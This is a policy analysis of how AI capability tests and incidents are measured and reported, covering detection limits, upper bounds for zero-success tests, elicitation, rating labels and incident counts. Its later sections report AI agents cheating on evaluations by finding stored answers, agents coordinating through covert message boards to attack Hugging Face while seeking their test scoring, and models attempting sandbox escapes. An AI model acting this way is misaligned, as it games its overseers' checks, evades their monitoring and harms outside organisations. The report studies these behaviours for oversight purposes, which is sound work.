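| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |

The middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a 10,000-fold range. A developer could train one model on 2 billion tokens and its successor on 9 trillion, and report the same band for both. Models trained on 11 trillion and 60 trillion tokens would also share a band, "over 10 trillion". Providers may also leave out datasets that keep changing, so the total they use to choose a band may be incomplete.

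The European Commission calls these ranges "very broad" and says it wanted to protect trade secrets, including how providers select and mix their data. It chose the level of detail for each field according to what people need to exercise their legal rights. For example, a newspaper that wants to know whether a developer copied its articles would learn little from an exact token count and more from a list of websites. The template is stricter about websites and requires most providers to name the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content.

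That is a good defence of the bands for copyright purposes. It works less well for researchers tracking how fast training data are growing, but the template was not mainly for them. The template leaves room for providers to volunteer more detail.

### Digits and accuracy

The European form and EPA's guidance both control how many digits a company writes, but neither makes the company measure better. Similarly, the European pollutant register has operators report releases to three significant digits, so a plant that calculates 123,456 kilograms of a pollutant reports 123,000. Rounding to three digits changes a figure by at most half a per cent, but the calculation behind it could still be wrong by 50 per cent.

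The EU's emissions trading system instead limits how uncertain a measurement may be. Power stations and factories in the system must hand over one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, so an error in the figure costs somebody money. The limits are in the system's monitoring regulation, adopted in 2018 and amended several times since. It defines uncertainty as a 95% interval around the measured value, taking into account systematic errors such as a meter that always reads low.

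| Tier | Fuel burned in the year | Carbon dioxide measured in the chimney |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±7.5% | ±10% |
| 2 | ±5% | ±7.5% |
| 3 | ±2.5% | ±5% |
| 4 | ±1.5% | ±2.5% |

An installation that emits more than 50,000 tonnes a year normally has to reach the highest tier for its main fuels. Its operator can use a lower tier by showing that the highest is technically impossible or unreasonably expensive. Smaller installations face looser limits. Operators support their claims with an uncertainty assessment based on evidence such as fuel-meter calibration.

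Suppose a power station burns 250,000 tonnes of coal and each tonne produces 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, for total emissions of 600,000 tonnes. In tier 4, the fuel measurement may be off by 1.5%, or 9,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In tier 1, it may be off by 45,000 tonnes. At an illustrative price of €70 an allowance, those errors are worth €630,000 and €3.15 million. The operator reports a whole number of tonnes in either case, so readers can judge the figure's accuracy only from the tier.

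A rule about how many digits to report takes almost no effort to follow, but a rule about accuracy may require a new meter. AI regulators could still set an accuracy rule for training compute, where the 30% margin is already a loose version of one. They could set a tighter limit only for developers near 10²⁵ operations, much as the trading system has stricter requirements for large emitters. Harm to people is much harder to measure, so the most a rule can require is that the developer state how uncertain its figure is.

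### When a range is the better answer

Supporters of ranges usually argue first that they make reporting less work. In 2005, EPA's *TRI Reporting Forms Modification Rule* introduced range codes for some other parts of the TRI form to reduce the reporting burden. For releases, a range saves work only when a company can choose the band without calculating the number. For example, a workshop may know that it lost at least two gallons of toluene and no more than one 55-gallon drum. That is roughly 15 to 400 pounds, so it can enter code B without a more exact estimate.

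A rounded range can also avoid false exactness, to which regulators are as prone as companies. In its PFAS rule, EPA expected between 623 and 2,015 extra reports a year and put the first-year cost at "approximately $3,318,492 and $10,733,149". The two cost figures differ by more than a factor of three, so the last five or six digits of each are worthless. "$3 million to $11 million" would have been just as useful.

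If a data tool converts band B to the single number 250, the number looks as exact as any other, and readers can't tell that it stands for a range. An authority that accepts ranges should therefore publish both ends of each range and, when it adds ranges up, give a lowest and highest total.

Bands make enforcement harder. If a plant reports 100 pounds and an inspector finds evidence of 450, the plant has to explain the difference. If it reported code B, both amounts fall within the reported band. A band can still work for enforcement if its edge matches the legal threshold, because the inspector then needs to know only which side of the edge the true figure is on. California's threshold of more than 50 deaths and serious injuries would fall inside a band of 11 to 100. Splitting that band into 11 to 50 and 51 to 100 would put an edge at the threshold.

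Confidentiality is the best reason for publishing a range. A regulator that holds the exact figures can publish a range for each company and an accurate total for all of them. This solves the problem of the 100 plants without revealing any one plant's exact figure. It would work less well in AI, where few companies train the largest models. If a regulator published the total for two developers, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's.

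### Bands for people affected

An AI incident form could have a field for "people affected" with bands that rise by factors of ten: 1 to 10, 11 to 100, 101 to 1,000, 1,001 to 10,000 and so on. The developer of the faulty medical assistant, which estimated that 7,311 people were affected, would tick the fourth box, and so would a developer whose product had misled 1,100 people. If the second developer's fault came back the next year and affected 9,900 people, that developer would tick the same box again.

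The alternative is to report a central value with a low and a high figure. The developer has logs for only one of the three months. If it believes use in each missing month was between 50% and 150% of the recorded level, its total runs from about 4,900 to 9,700. It can report "about 7,300, between 4,900 and 9,700" and add that it counted 2,437 directly. An official would then know the likely size, the plausible range, and how much of the figure comes from logs.

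These entries are also easier to add. Suppose ten developers each report 3,000 people, with a range of 2,000 to 4,000. The central total is 30,000. If the errors are independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, and the margin on the total grows only with the square root of the number of reports:

1,000 × √10 ≈ 3,200

The total is then about 27,000 to 33,000, compared with 10,000 to 100,000 for ten reports in the same tenfold band. The narrower range depends on the developers' errors being independent. If all ten assumed steady use when use was in fact falling everywhere, their errors would be in the same direction, and the safer range for the total would be 20,000 to 40,000, which is still much narrower than the range from the bands.

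One objection is that developers will invent the low and high figures. People often make such ranges too narrow, and a company may have its own reasons to prefer a low upper figure. An authority could ask for the assumption behind each figure, such as "half the recorded use", which outsiders can dispute. It could also compare the ranges with later counts. If 40 out of 100 later counts fall outside ranges that developers called 90% intervals, the authority will know to widen the ranges.

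Bands would still have two uses. In the first hours of an incident, a developer may know only that the fault reached more than a hundred people and fewer than ten thousand. The developer should be able to report that range without making up a central value. Bands could also protect privacy. If a report names a small hospital and states that the fault harmed two patients, neighbours may be able to work out who they are. The authority could keep the exact count and publish "1 to 10".

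## Capability tests with negative, uncertain or off-scale results

A band such as "1 to 10" shows that a fault reached at least one person. When a test finds nothing, the range starts at zero and its upper end depends on the test's sensitivity, which chemists describe by the method's detection limit.

A negative result means little without the test's detection limit. *Regional Guidance on Handling Chemical Concentration Data Near the Detection Limit* (Smith, 1991), written for EPA's Philadelphia office, gives the example of trichloroethene, an industrial solvent, in drinking water. If a laboratory finds none using a method with a detection limit of 50 parts per billion, the water may still be unsafe, but if the limit is 0.05 parts per billion, the risk is acceptable. Smith calls it inappropriate "both technically and ethically" to leave out the limit, because this hides how much risk the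 test could have missed.

### How EPA treats a chemical that nobody detected

A laboratory can find its detection limit by analysing seven samples that contain little or none of the chemical. Three times the standard deviation of the results gives the limit at roughly 99% confidence, according to EPA's Emission Measurement Center. If the standard deviation is 0.02 parts per billion, the limit is 0.06 parts per billion. Above a higher limit, called the quantitation limit, the laboratory can measure the amount with a stated precision, often within 30%. Between the two limits, the laboratory can be confident that the chemical is present, but its measurement of the amount is rough.

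An analyst calculating an average must decide how to treat negative results. Suppose two wells contain 12 and 8 micrograms of a solvent per litre, and the laboratory, whose detection limit is 5 micrograms per litre, detects none in two others.

| Treatment of the two negative results | Average of the wells |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 10 |
| Count each as 5, the full limit | 7.5 |
| Count each as 2.5, half the limit | 6.25 |
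| Count each as zero | 5 |

*Detection limits*, guidance from Minnesota's pollution agency (MPCA), advises against the first and last treatments. Leaving out the negative results raises the average because only the dirtier wells remain.

Smith recommends using half the detection limit for a chemical that may well be present. To judge whether it may be, the analyst considers whether the chemical reaches a hazardous concentration anywhere on the site, whether the sample came from downstream of or next to a place where the laboratory detected it, and whether the chemical could have travelled that far or similar chemicals from the site appear in the sample. If using half the limit would change the risk estimate much, the analyst should consider a statistical model instead, provided that more than about half of the samples contain measurable amounts.

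In one of Smith's examples, the groundwater under a site contains 500 micrograms of trichloroethene per litre. Tests of a household well downstream detect no trichloroethene but do find other solvents from the site. The detection limit is 5 micrograms per litre, and the analyst assumes half of that, 2.5. In another example, tests of 20 soil samples detect no PCBs, a group of persistent industrial chemicals, and nobody has ever dumped PCBs at the site, so the analyst assumes zero.

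EPA has no single rule, however. Smith rejects the full limit because it always overstates the average. EMC suggests it for a risk analysis of one facility, where assuming the worst case protects public health. For emission factors, which should represent an average plant, EMC says half the limit is typical. EPA's *Detection Limits Best Practices Guide* (2025), for organisations that submit water data, prefers a blank result with the detection limit recorded beside it. It accepts half the limit as valid but doesn't recommend it, since readers may mistake the number for a measurement. A blank also lets an analyst apply Smith's method later.

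The Toxics Release Inventory gives readers less information. A plant that tests its stormwater and doesn't detect a chemical enters zero for the stormwater share of its release, and a plant with no such data enters "NA", so readers can tell the two apart. EPA's *EPCRA 313 Questions and Answers* (2024) adds that a reported zero needs a basis-of-estimate code. That code doesn't include the detection limit, so a zero from a crude test looks the same as one from a sensitive test.

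### No successes in ten attempts

In a capability test, each attempt is like a sample. Suppose a model tries n times to break into a test network and always fails. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make this chance only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When n is large, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

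| Attempts, all failed | Quick bound, 3/n | Exact 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of about one in four attempts. At that rate, ten more attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. This matters most for attacks that are easy to repeat, such as guessing at flaws in thousands of websites, and less where the first failure alerts the defenders.

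Half the upper bound would be a poor substitute for a result of 0 of 10. Half of 26% is 13%, but another common formula, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, gives 1 in 12, or about 8%. Nobody measured either number, so a developer should report "0 of 10, upper bound 26%" and let readers choose an estimate if they need one.

Smith's questions are more useful for AI than the half-limit itself. If a model fails to complete an attack but gets through most of the stages, or a closely related model has completed it, the model may well have a low but nonzero success rate. Either piece of evidence is like finding other solvents in the household well. If the model can't complete the first stage in any attempt, it's reasonable to assume a success rate of zero.

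### When attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that one failure gives no information about the next. Attempts at the same task often fail for the same reason, and then a hundred of them provide much less evidence than the number suggests. A standard adjustment divides the number of attempts by a factor that depends on m, the attempts per task, and r, the correlation between attempts at the same task:

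effective attempts = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Suppose a developer makes ten attempts at each of ten tasks, and r is 0.5. The 100 attempts then count as about 18 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 3% to about 15%. If r is 1, attempts at the same task always have the same outcome, so the 100 attempts count as only ten and the bound is 26% again. When every attempt fails, the developer can't estimate r from the data, and should therefore report the number of tasks as well as the number of attempts.

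All the attempts may also fail because of a fault in the test. If someone set up the test network with a wrong password, even an expert hacker would score 0 of 100. Laboratories guard against this kind of error by "spiking" a sample with a known amount of the chemical they are testing for and checking that their method finds it. A developer could similarly ask a human expert to complete the same tasks with the same tools. If the expert can't finish them either, the model's score of 0 is not evidence that it lacks the capability.

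A model may also fail because the testers didn't do enough to bring out its abilities. Doing so is called elicitation, and it includes writing better prompts, giving the model tools, allowing it more time and training it further on similar tasks. A model that scores 0 of 10 with one hour per attempt might score 3 of 10 with ten hours. EMC describes a pollution rule for a similar problem. A waste incinerator's operator may count undetected dioxins as zero only if the test lasts at least four hours. A longer test collects more gas, so it can detect smaller amounts. An AI rule could likewise accept "no successes" only from a test with a minimum amount of time and computing per attempt.

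### Three successes in ten attempts

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the institute's network-attack range, a simulated computer network built for practising attacks, in 3 of 10 attempts. The observed rate is 30%, with an exact 95% interval of about 7% to 65%. Wilson's formula, which produces slightly narrower intervals for small samples, gives 11% to 60%, so a report should name the method it uses.

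In a chemist's terms, the institute has detected the ability but not quantified it. One complete success shows that the model can finish this range, and three make it less likely that a scoring error explains the result. But the success rate could be anywhere between one in fourteen and two in three. The institute would need around 80 attempts to narrow the interval to about 10 percentage points either side of the estimate.

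Small samples also make models hard to compare. Suppose a hypothetical second model finished the range in 0 of 10 attempts. If the two models were equally able and had three successes between them, all three would go to Mythos Preview by chance about 10% of the time. A headline saying that only Mythos Preview "can" finish the range would match the test results, but ten more attempts might prove it wrong.

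The interval also assumes that the attempts were independent. Since all ten were on the same range, it describes how the model might do in further attempts on that range. It doesn't measure how well the model would do against another network, and more attempts on the same range wouldn't change that.

### The biology trial

Detecting smaller effects takes much larger tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong and colleagues, describes the largest public randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory biology that could be misused. Models had outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory planning, but nobody knew how much they helped beginners do the laboratory work itself. The few earlier hands-on studies had ten or fewer participants or were short. If a study has five people in each group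 and none succeed, the upper bound on each group's success rate is still 45%.

Some of the trial's 153 participants could use language models and the internet, and the others only the internet. The researchers registered their plan in advance, had independent judges assess the results, and registered the statistical analysis before learning who had been in which group. These precautions make it harder to choose a convenient outcome afterwards.

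Of the 77 people with language models, 4 (5.2%) completed the whole series of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 people without them (6.6%). One more success in the first group would have made the two rates almost equal. The difference was not statistically significant, meaning a gap of this size could easily arise by chance if the models had no effect.

The trial was too small to show that the models made no difference. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.22 to 2.8, so the result is consistent with the models cutting novices' chances of success by about three-quarters or almost tripling them. If the models had doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had only about a 30% chance of finding a significant difference. Raising that chance to 80% would have required about 320 people in each group, four times as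 many as the trial had.

The individual tasks are more informative, because more people succeeded at them. The group with language models did better at four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that help from a language model multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than their planned comparison.

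Anthropic's uplift figure of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 falls just inside that interval, so the two trials don't contradict each other. Averaging them would be a mistake, because Anthropic scored written plans for acquiring a biological weapon, while Hong and colleagues had people do laboratory work.

If a safety framework set its threshold at a doubling of novices' success, the biology trial could neither show nor rule out that the models of mid-2025 had crossed it, since 2 lies well inside the interval. A report that shortened this to "no significant uplift" would be statistically accurate but misleading about the risk. Even a much larger trial with a clearly negative result would apply only to the models it tested, and developers have since released more capable ones.

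### Off the top of the scale

Tests can also be too easy. To measure what it calls a time horizon, METR gives a model tasks of different lengths, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The model's success rate usually falls as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the results. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

This works only if some tasks are long enough that the model often fails them. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It therefore reported the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours".

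EPA's guide for water data calls a measurement above the instrument's range an "over-detect" and treats it like a non-detect. The submitter leaves the result blank and records the limit and its type. The guide warns against also recording a lower limit for an over-detect, because some search tools display only the lower limit.

If a chart maker drops "at least" from "at least 16 hours", the chart shows a horizon of 16 hours for that model and for the next one off the scale. Suppose their true horizons are 20 and 60 hours. Progress would seem to have stopped, although the second model can handle tasks three times as long. Plotting each model as an arrow pointing up from 16 would avoid this mistake, as would omitting the point and stating the limit in words. Deleting the model would bias the trend downward, just as deleting clean wells biases average contamination upward.

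An off-scale result can still show whether a model exceeds a threshold. If a rule applied to models with a horizon above 8 hours, a result of "at least 16 hours" would be enough to show that the model was covered. If the rule applied above 40 hours, the evaluator couldn't tell from this result and would have to build longer tasks.

### The same model at 11 hours or 270

In June 2026 METR gave three figures for the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The difference came from how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not regard these figures as robust.

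An invented example shows why scoring matters. In 20 attempts at a long task, a model succeeds without cheating 8 times, fails 6 times, and gets the right result by cheating 6 times, for example by finding the stored answer.

| Rule for the six cheating attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| Leave them out | 8 of 14 | 57% |
| Count them as successes | 14 of 20 | 70% |

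This task is longer than the model's 50% horizon under the first rule and shorter under the other two. If the model cheats mostly on long tasks, the choice of rule changes the part of the curve that determines the horizon, so a modest change in the success rate can change the horizon greatly. The horizon is always lowest when cheating counts as failure and highest when it counts as success. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest figure was at least 24 times the lowest.

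Counting cheating as failure measures how much honest work the model can do, which is what an employer would want to know. But it can understate danger, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the task without cheating. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets the required result by any means, and probably overstates its skill at the task. Excluding cheating attempts gives a fair estimate only if the model cheats as often on tasks it could have solved as on tasks it couldn't, which seems unlikely.

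If a report gave only "71 hours", readers couldn't tell whether the model was far better than one with an honest horizon of 12 hours or slightly worse. The report also has to give the scoring rule and the number of attempts that involved cheating. That number is also a safety finding. METR's investigation found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were apparently trying mainly to learn how their own test was scored, so a high rate of cheating may be a sign of dangerous behavior as well as a problem for the measurement.

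As with compute estimates, the developer should choose how to count cheating before it sees the results. Otherwise it can count cheating as success to advertise a capable model, or as failure to stay below a safety threshold. When the three rules produce very different results, the developer should publish all three, as METR did.

### Turning the evidence into yes or no

A developer's safety framework normally requires the developer to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold. If the threshold is a 20% success rate on a difficult network-attack test, a result can show that the model is below it, show that the model is above it, or be inconclusive.

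| Result | 95% bounds on the success rate | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 40 | 0.6% to 17% | Below the threshold |
| 0 of 10 | Up to 26% | Cannot rule it out |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | Cannot rule it out |
| 30 of 100 | 21% to 40% | Above the threshold |

The developer can clear the model that succeeded twice but not the one that never succeeded, because it tested the second model only ten times. Four more attempts without a success would lower that model's upper bound to 19%.

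Real thresholds are harder to apply because most are descriptions without numbers. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is at the Critical level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. The framework doesn't specify how many attempts the model may need. OpenAI's staff have to judge whether success on a practice range, or a break-in during a test, shows that the model has that ability.

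Developers increasingly apply safeguards when they can't rule out a dangerous capability. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections without having established that the model needed them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) treated the model, as a precaution, as High in cybersecurity, the level below Critical.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, and paused internal work on it that did not meet strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* named it OpenAI's first model at the Critical level. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later, with the full cyber abilities limited to a small group of testers.

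The August statement describes the limits of the evidence, while the September rating assigns the model to a level. The rating alone doesn't show whether a developer has demonstrated the ability or has only stopped trying to rule it out. GPT-5.3-Codex was rated "High" as a precaution, and a model with a long record of successful attacks would get the same rating, so a count of models rated High would include both without distinguishing them.

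A precautionary rule, like an upper-bound rule for compute, gives developers a reason to test carefully. If a rule required safeguards only after proof of danger, a company that tested its model with ten attempts would be less likely to face restrictions than one that used a thousand. Precaution is also easy to justify when the capability is helping someone build a biological weapon, because a missed danger could do far more harm than a false alarm.

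The objection is that no finite test can completely rule out a capability. Even 1,000 attempts without a success leave an upper bound of 0.3% on the success rate, and a critic can always suggest a better prompt. If developers took "cannot rule out" literally, they would place every model at the highest level, and the levels would no longer distinguish between models. A company might also find it cheaper to declare a model dangerous than to test it thoroughly, and the public would then learn little about what the model can do.

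Both problems are manageable if the developer states in advance which result would rule the ability out, such as an upper bound below 5% after a fixed amount of elicitation. The developer should also label the rating "demonstrated", "not ruled out" or "ruled out". The label would tell readers what kind of evidence is behind a capability level, as the basis-of-estimate code does for a reported release of toluene.

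### What the reporting standards ask for

The EU Code of Practice requires the providers that sign it to send the AI Office a Model Report on each of their most capable models. This requirement is in the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to "the small number of providers of the most advanced models", according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

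Independent researchers have proposed a more detailed checklist for public reports. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin and colleagues, lists 28 criteria in six categories for reports on tests of chemical and biological abilities, and includes examples of good reporting. The checklist is meant to ensure that reports give outsiders enough information to judge a test's quality, and it can also be used to grade existing reports.

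The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two documents for voluntary use in early 2026: a draft guide, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, in January, and a companion report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, in February.

| Document | Number of attempts or questions | Uncertainty | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
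| EU Code, Model Report | Asks for rigorous tests and a description of each, but sets no minimum number | Asks for explanations of uncertainties and for a safety margin around risk levels | Requires state-of-the-art elicitation and an account of how it was done |
| STREAM | Asks for the number of test questions and of repeated runs | Asks for confidence intervals or a similar measure | Asks for the methods, the model version and any safeguards active during the test |
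| NIST drafts | Treat the number of questions and repeats as part of the test's design | Ask evaluators to calculate and report it | Ask for the settings and tools that affect the result |

The Code also requires at least five randomly chosen samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. This minimum is the same whether the developer ran 10 attempts or 10,000. The samples would help an official spot a broken password or a cheating model, which a confidence interval would not reveal.

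The NIST companion report draws a distinction that matters for small tests, between a model's score on a fixed list of questions and its expected score on all questions of that kind. Suppose a model answers the same 50 questions 100 times each and averages 60%. Those 5,000 answers estimate the first score to within about one point. As an estimate of the second, 60% could still be off by more than 10 points, because the test samples only 50 questions. Developers usually want to make claims about the second score, so an interval that reflects only the variation between repeated runs will be too narrow.

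*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three model reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. All three predate STREAM, so any gaps show what developers chose to report without guidance, not that they broke a commitment. The comparison also covers only what the companies published, and a company may have calculated an interval without reporting it.

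The first version of STREAM covers only chemical and biological tests, mainly those made up of fixed questions. Its requirements would fit a network-attack range well enough, but it would need a separate entry for how cheating is scored. None of the three documents requires a developer to state an upper bound when a model scores zero, although a developer following STREAM's criterion on uncertainty would normally calculate one.

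Developers could report most of what readers need in a few lines. For a negative result, they could write: "0 of 40 attempts, 10 at each of 4 tasks; up to 8 hours per attempt; cheating counted as failure; a human expert completed all 4 tasks; upper bound 7% if attempts are independent, 53% if attempts at the same task always end the same way." The wide gap between the two upper bounds reflects how little can be concluded from four tasks.

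### What is safe to publish

A detailed report can help people misuse a model. If a developer publishes the prompts that got a model to plan a pathogen's production, others can copy them. If the developer describes which stage of an attack the model failed at, an attacker can see where to add human help. Publishing test questions can also make later models' scores overstate their ability, because those models may learn the answers in training.

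But secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The STREAM comparison notes that several developers already share many details with selected outside bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, and argues that fuller public reporting would let a wider range of experts suggest better methods. An institute with a dozen specialists may miss an error that a statistician elsewhere would quickly find.

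Developers can publish the number of attempts, the confidence interval, the hours allowed, the rule for cheating and whether there was a human comparison. These are among the details that matter most for judging a result, and they don't help anyone make a weapon. Developers can still withhold the prompts, the model's answers and the laboratory protocols, and state what kind of information is missing and which outside body has seen it.

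A success rate for one named pathogen could help an attacker choose the model and method most likely to work. In that case, the developer could publish a combined rate for several pathogens and give the separate rates to the authority. But a combined rate can hide a dangerous exception. For example, a model that succeeds in 0 of 10 attempts on each of nine pathogens and 8 of 10 on a tenth has a combined rate of 8 in 100. The developer should therefore also state publicly whether any single result crossed its threshold, without saying which.

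Publishing network-attack results raises less concern. Knowing that Mythos Preview finished a practice range in 3 of 10 attempts doesn't give an attacker a technique, and developers already advertise their models' programming and security skills. The main reason to withhold such results is that the model found an unrepaired flaw in real software during the test. Software companies already keep flaws secret until they have fixed them, and the same delay would work for the part of a capability report that describes a flaw.

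## Counting incidents and correcting first figures

Waiting for a flaw to be fixed also gives a company time to check its figures, but doesn't settle what it should count. If each of the 7,311 people who got a wrong dose from the medical assistant had asked twice, its developer could correctly report one incident (counting the fault), 7,311 (counting people) or 14,622 (counting answers). Comparing this developer with one that counts differently would therefore reveal more about how they count than about how safe their products are.

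### One breach, many counts

The tests that led to the Hugging Face breach involved tens of thousands of agents, each a separate running copy of an OpenAI model. Each agent had a hacking task from a test called ExploitGym. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave each other messages in a shared software store. On 11 July many of them began attacking Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the test would score them.

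METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) contains enough detail to describe the same event in at least seven units:

| Unit | Number | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches | 1 | One set of tests and one main target |
| Models | 2 | About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Agents launched | Tens of thousands | Known only roughly |
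| Agents on the message board | About 1,200 | A text search for the board's address in the agents' transcripts |
| Agents that joined the attack | About 700 | An AI model read the transcripts and flagged those that took part |
| Messages and files | Over 70,000 | METR sorted the raw entries and reassembled the files |
| Raw entries on the board | 1.2 million | Every entry whose name began with "zz", the agents' own marker |

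The search behind the figure of 1,200 found 1,196 transcripts. That figure is fairly reliable, although such a search could also include an agent that read the board but never posted. The figure of 700 is less reliable, because it counts any agent that did something clearly useful to the attack, such as looking online for leaked Hugging Face passwords. METR also used GPT-5.6 Sol for the flagging, and warns that its AI assistants made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time.

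The last two rows differ by a factor of about 17 because agents had to cut each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post it. METR identified roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, and thinks the entries it couldn't sort contain a few thousand more.

Hugging Face suffered one break-in, which is probably the most useful count for its customers. An engineer who wants to know how readily the models join an attack needs the number of agents. The number of messages mostly reflects how often each agent sent them. A company could truthfully report "one incident" to play down the event, while a critic could truthfully report 1.2 million unauthorised entries.

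A count also depends on the period it covers. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary for Redwood Research under the same title as METR's report, notes that the counts cover only 7 to 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, so a count for the whole episode would be higher.

In a smaller case, the UK AI Security Institute documented 19 actions by two models during its own tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, lists these events as one incident with four "reports", meaning published accounts. Someone could therefore give the count for the same tests as 1, 4 or 19.

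An authority could avoid most of this by defining an incident as one continuous episode with one main cause, and requiring separate counts of the models, agents, people and organisations involved. The EU Code of Practice partly conflicts with this approach because it lets a company add similar incidents to the report on the first one if they occur before the deadline. This saves paperwork and does no harm as long as the report gives the number of incidents it covers.

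### Counts and rates

In September 2026, the Axios article *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating "tens of thousands of incidents". The sources counted any case in which a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, whether or not it succeeded. The total covers both internal tests and real-world use, and some of the tests were deliberate attempts to make the models misbehave.

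Most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* reports this as "most yet to cause real-world harm", which leaves out the possibility that some harm went unnoticed.

Whether tens of thousands of incidents is a lot depends on how many test runs there were. Mills's sources said the companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs, or more. Thirty thousand incidents, each in a different run, would affect 10% of 300,000 runs but only 1% of 3 million.

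Mills also quotes Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), according to which Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox, a closed test environment, in 1.5% of runs. Anthropic emphasised that these were adversarial experiments in which the model couldn't complete the task without escaping. Mills doesn't give the number of runs, which makes the rate hard to judge. Three attempts in 200 runs would give a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 4.3%, while 150 in 10,000 would give about 1.3% to 1.8%.

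The 1.5% applies only to tasks that require an escape, and most of a company's test tasks don't. But such a situation can plausibly arise. METR reports that about 30% to 40% of the ExploitGym tasks may be impossible by the intended method, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. Testing what a model does when it can't succeed honestly is therefore a reasonable way to look for the next such breach.

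Anthropic's review of its old cybersecurity tests, which began after OpenAI disclosed the breach, gives a much lower rate. InfoQ's *Anthropic's Claude Breaches Sandbox During Model Security Evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents across six of them. The six affected runs are about 1 in 23,500, or 0.004%. The escape rate for Opus 5.5 is about 350 times as high, but the two rates are not interchangeable because the Opus 5.5 rate counts attempts in tests that tempted the model to escape, while the review counted actual break-ins at outside organisations.

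The right denominator for the review is also debatable. The models reached the internet because someone had misconfigured the network. If only 1,000 of the 141,006 runs had this fault, the rate among runs where a break-in was possible would be 0.6%.

The share of agents that joined the Hugging Face breach also depends on which agents are counted. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack, or 58%. METR also found that over 90% of the agents on the board were taking part at the height of the attack, but that figure leaves out agents that had stopped running or had not yet arrived. OpenAI withheld some quantitative details about the launches as intellectual property, so outsiders can't calculate the share of all launched agents that joined. It would be 3.5% if 20,000 agents were launched and 0.8% if 90,000 were.

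Reports need both the count and the rate because the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a developer cuts its escape rate from 1.5% to 0.5% while its runs grow from 100,000 to 1 million. The models are now a third as likely to escape in a given run, but the number of escapes has risen from 1,500 to 5,000.

### Deadlines for the first report

In Europe, both Article 73 and the Code of Practice set deadlines by the kind of harm.

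| Harm | Article 73 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement, harming people in several member states | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

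How a provider counts incidents can affect its reporting deadline. Suppose a hiring tool unlawfully rejects 5,000 applicants in several countries. The provider has two days to report if it treats this as one widespread infringement, but 15 days if it treats the rejections as 5,000 separate violations of individual rights.

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

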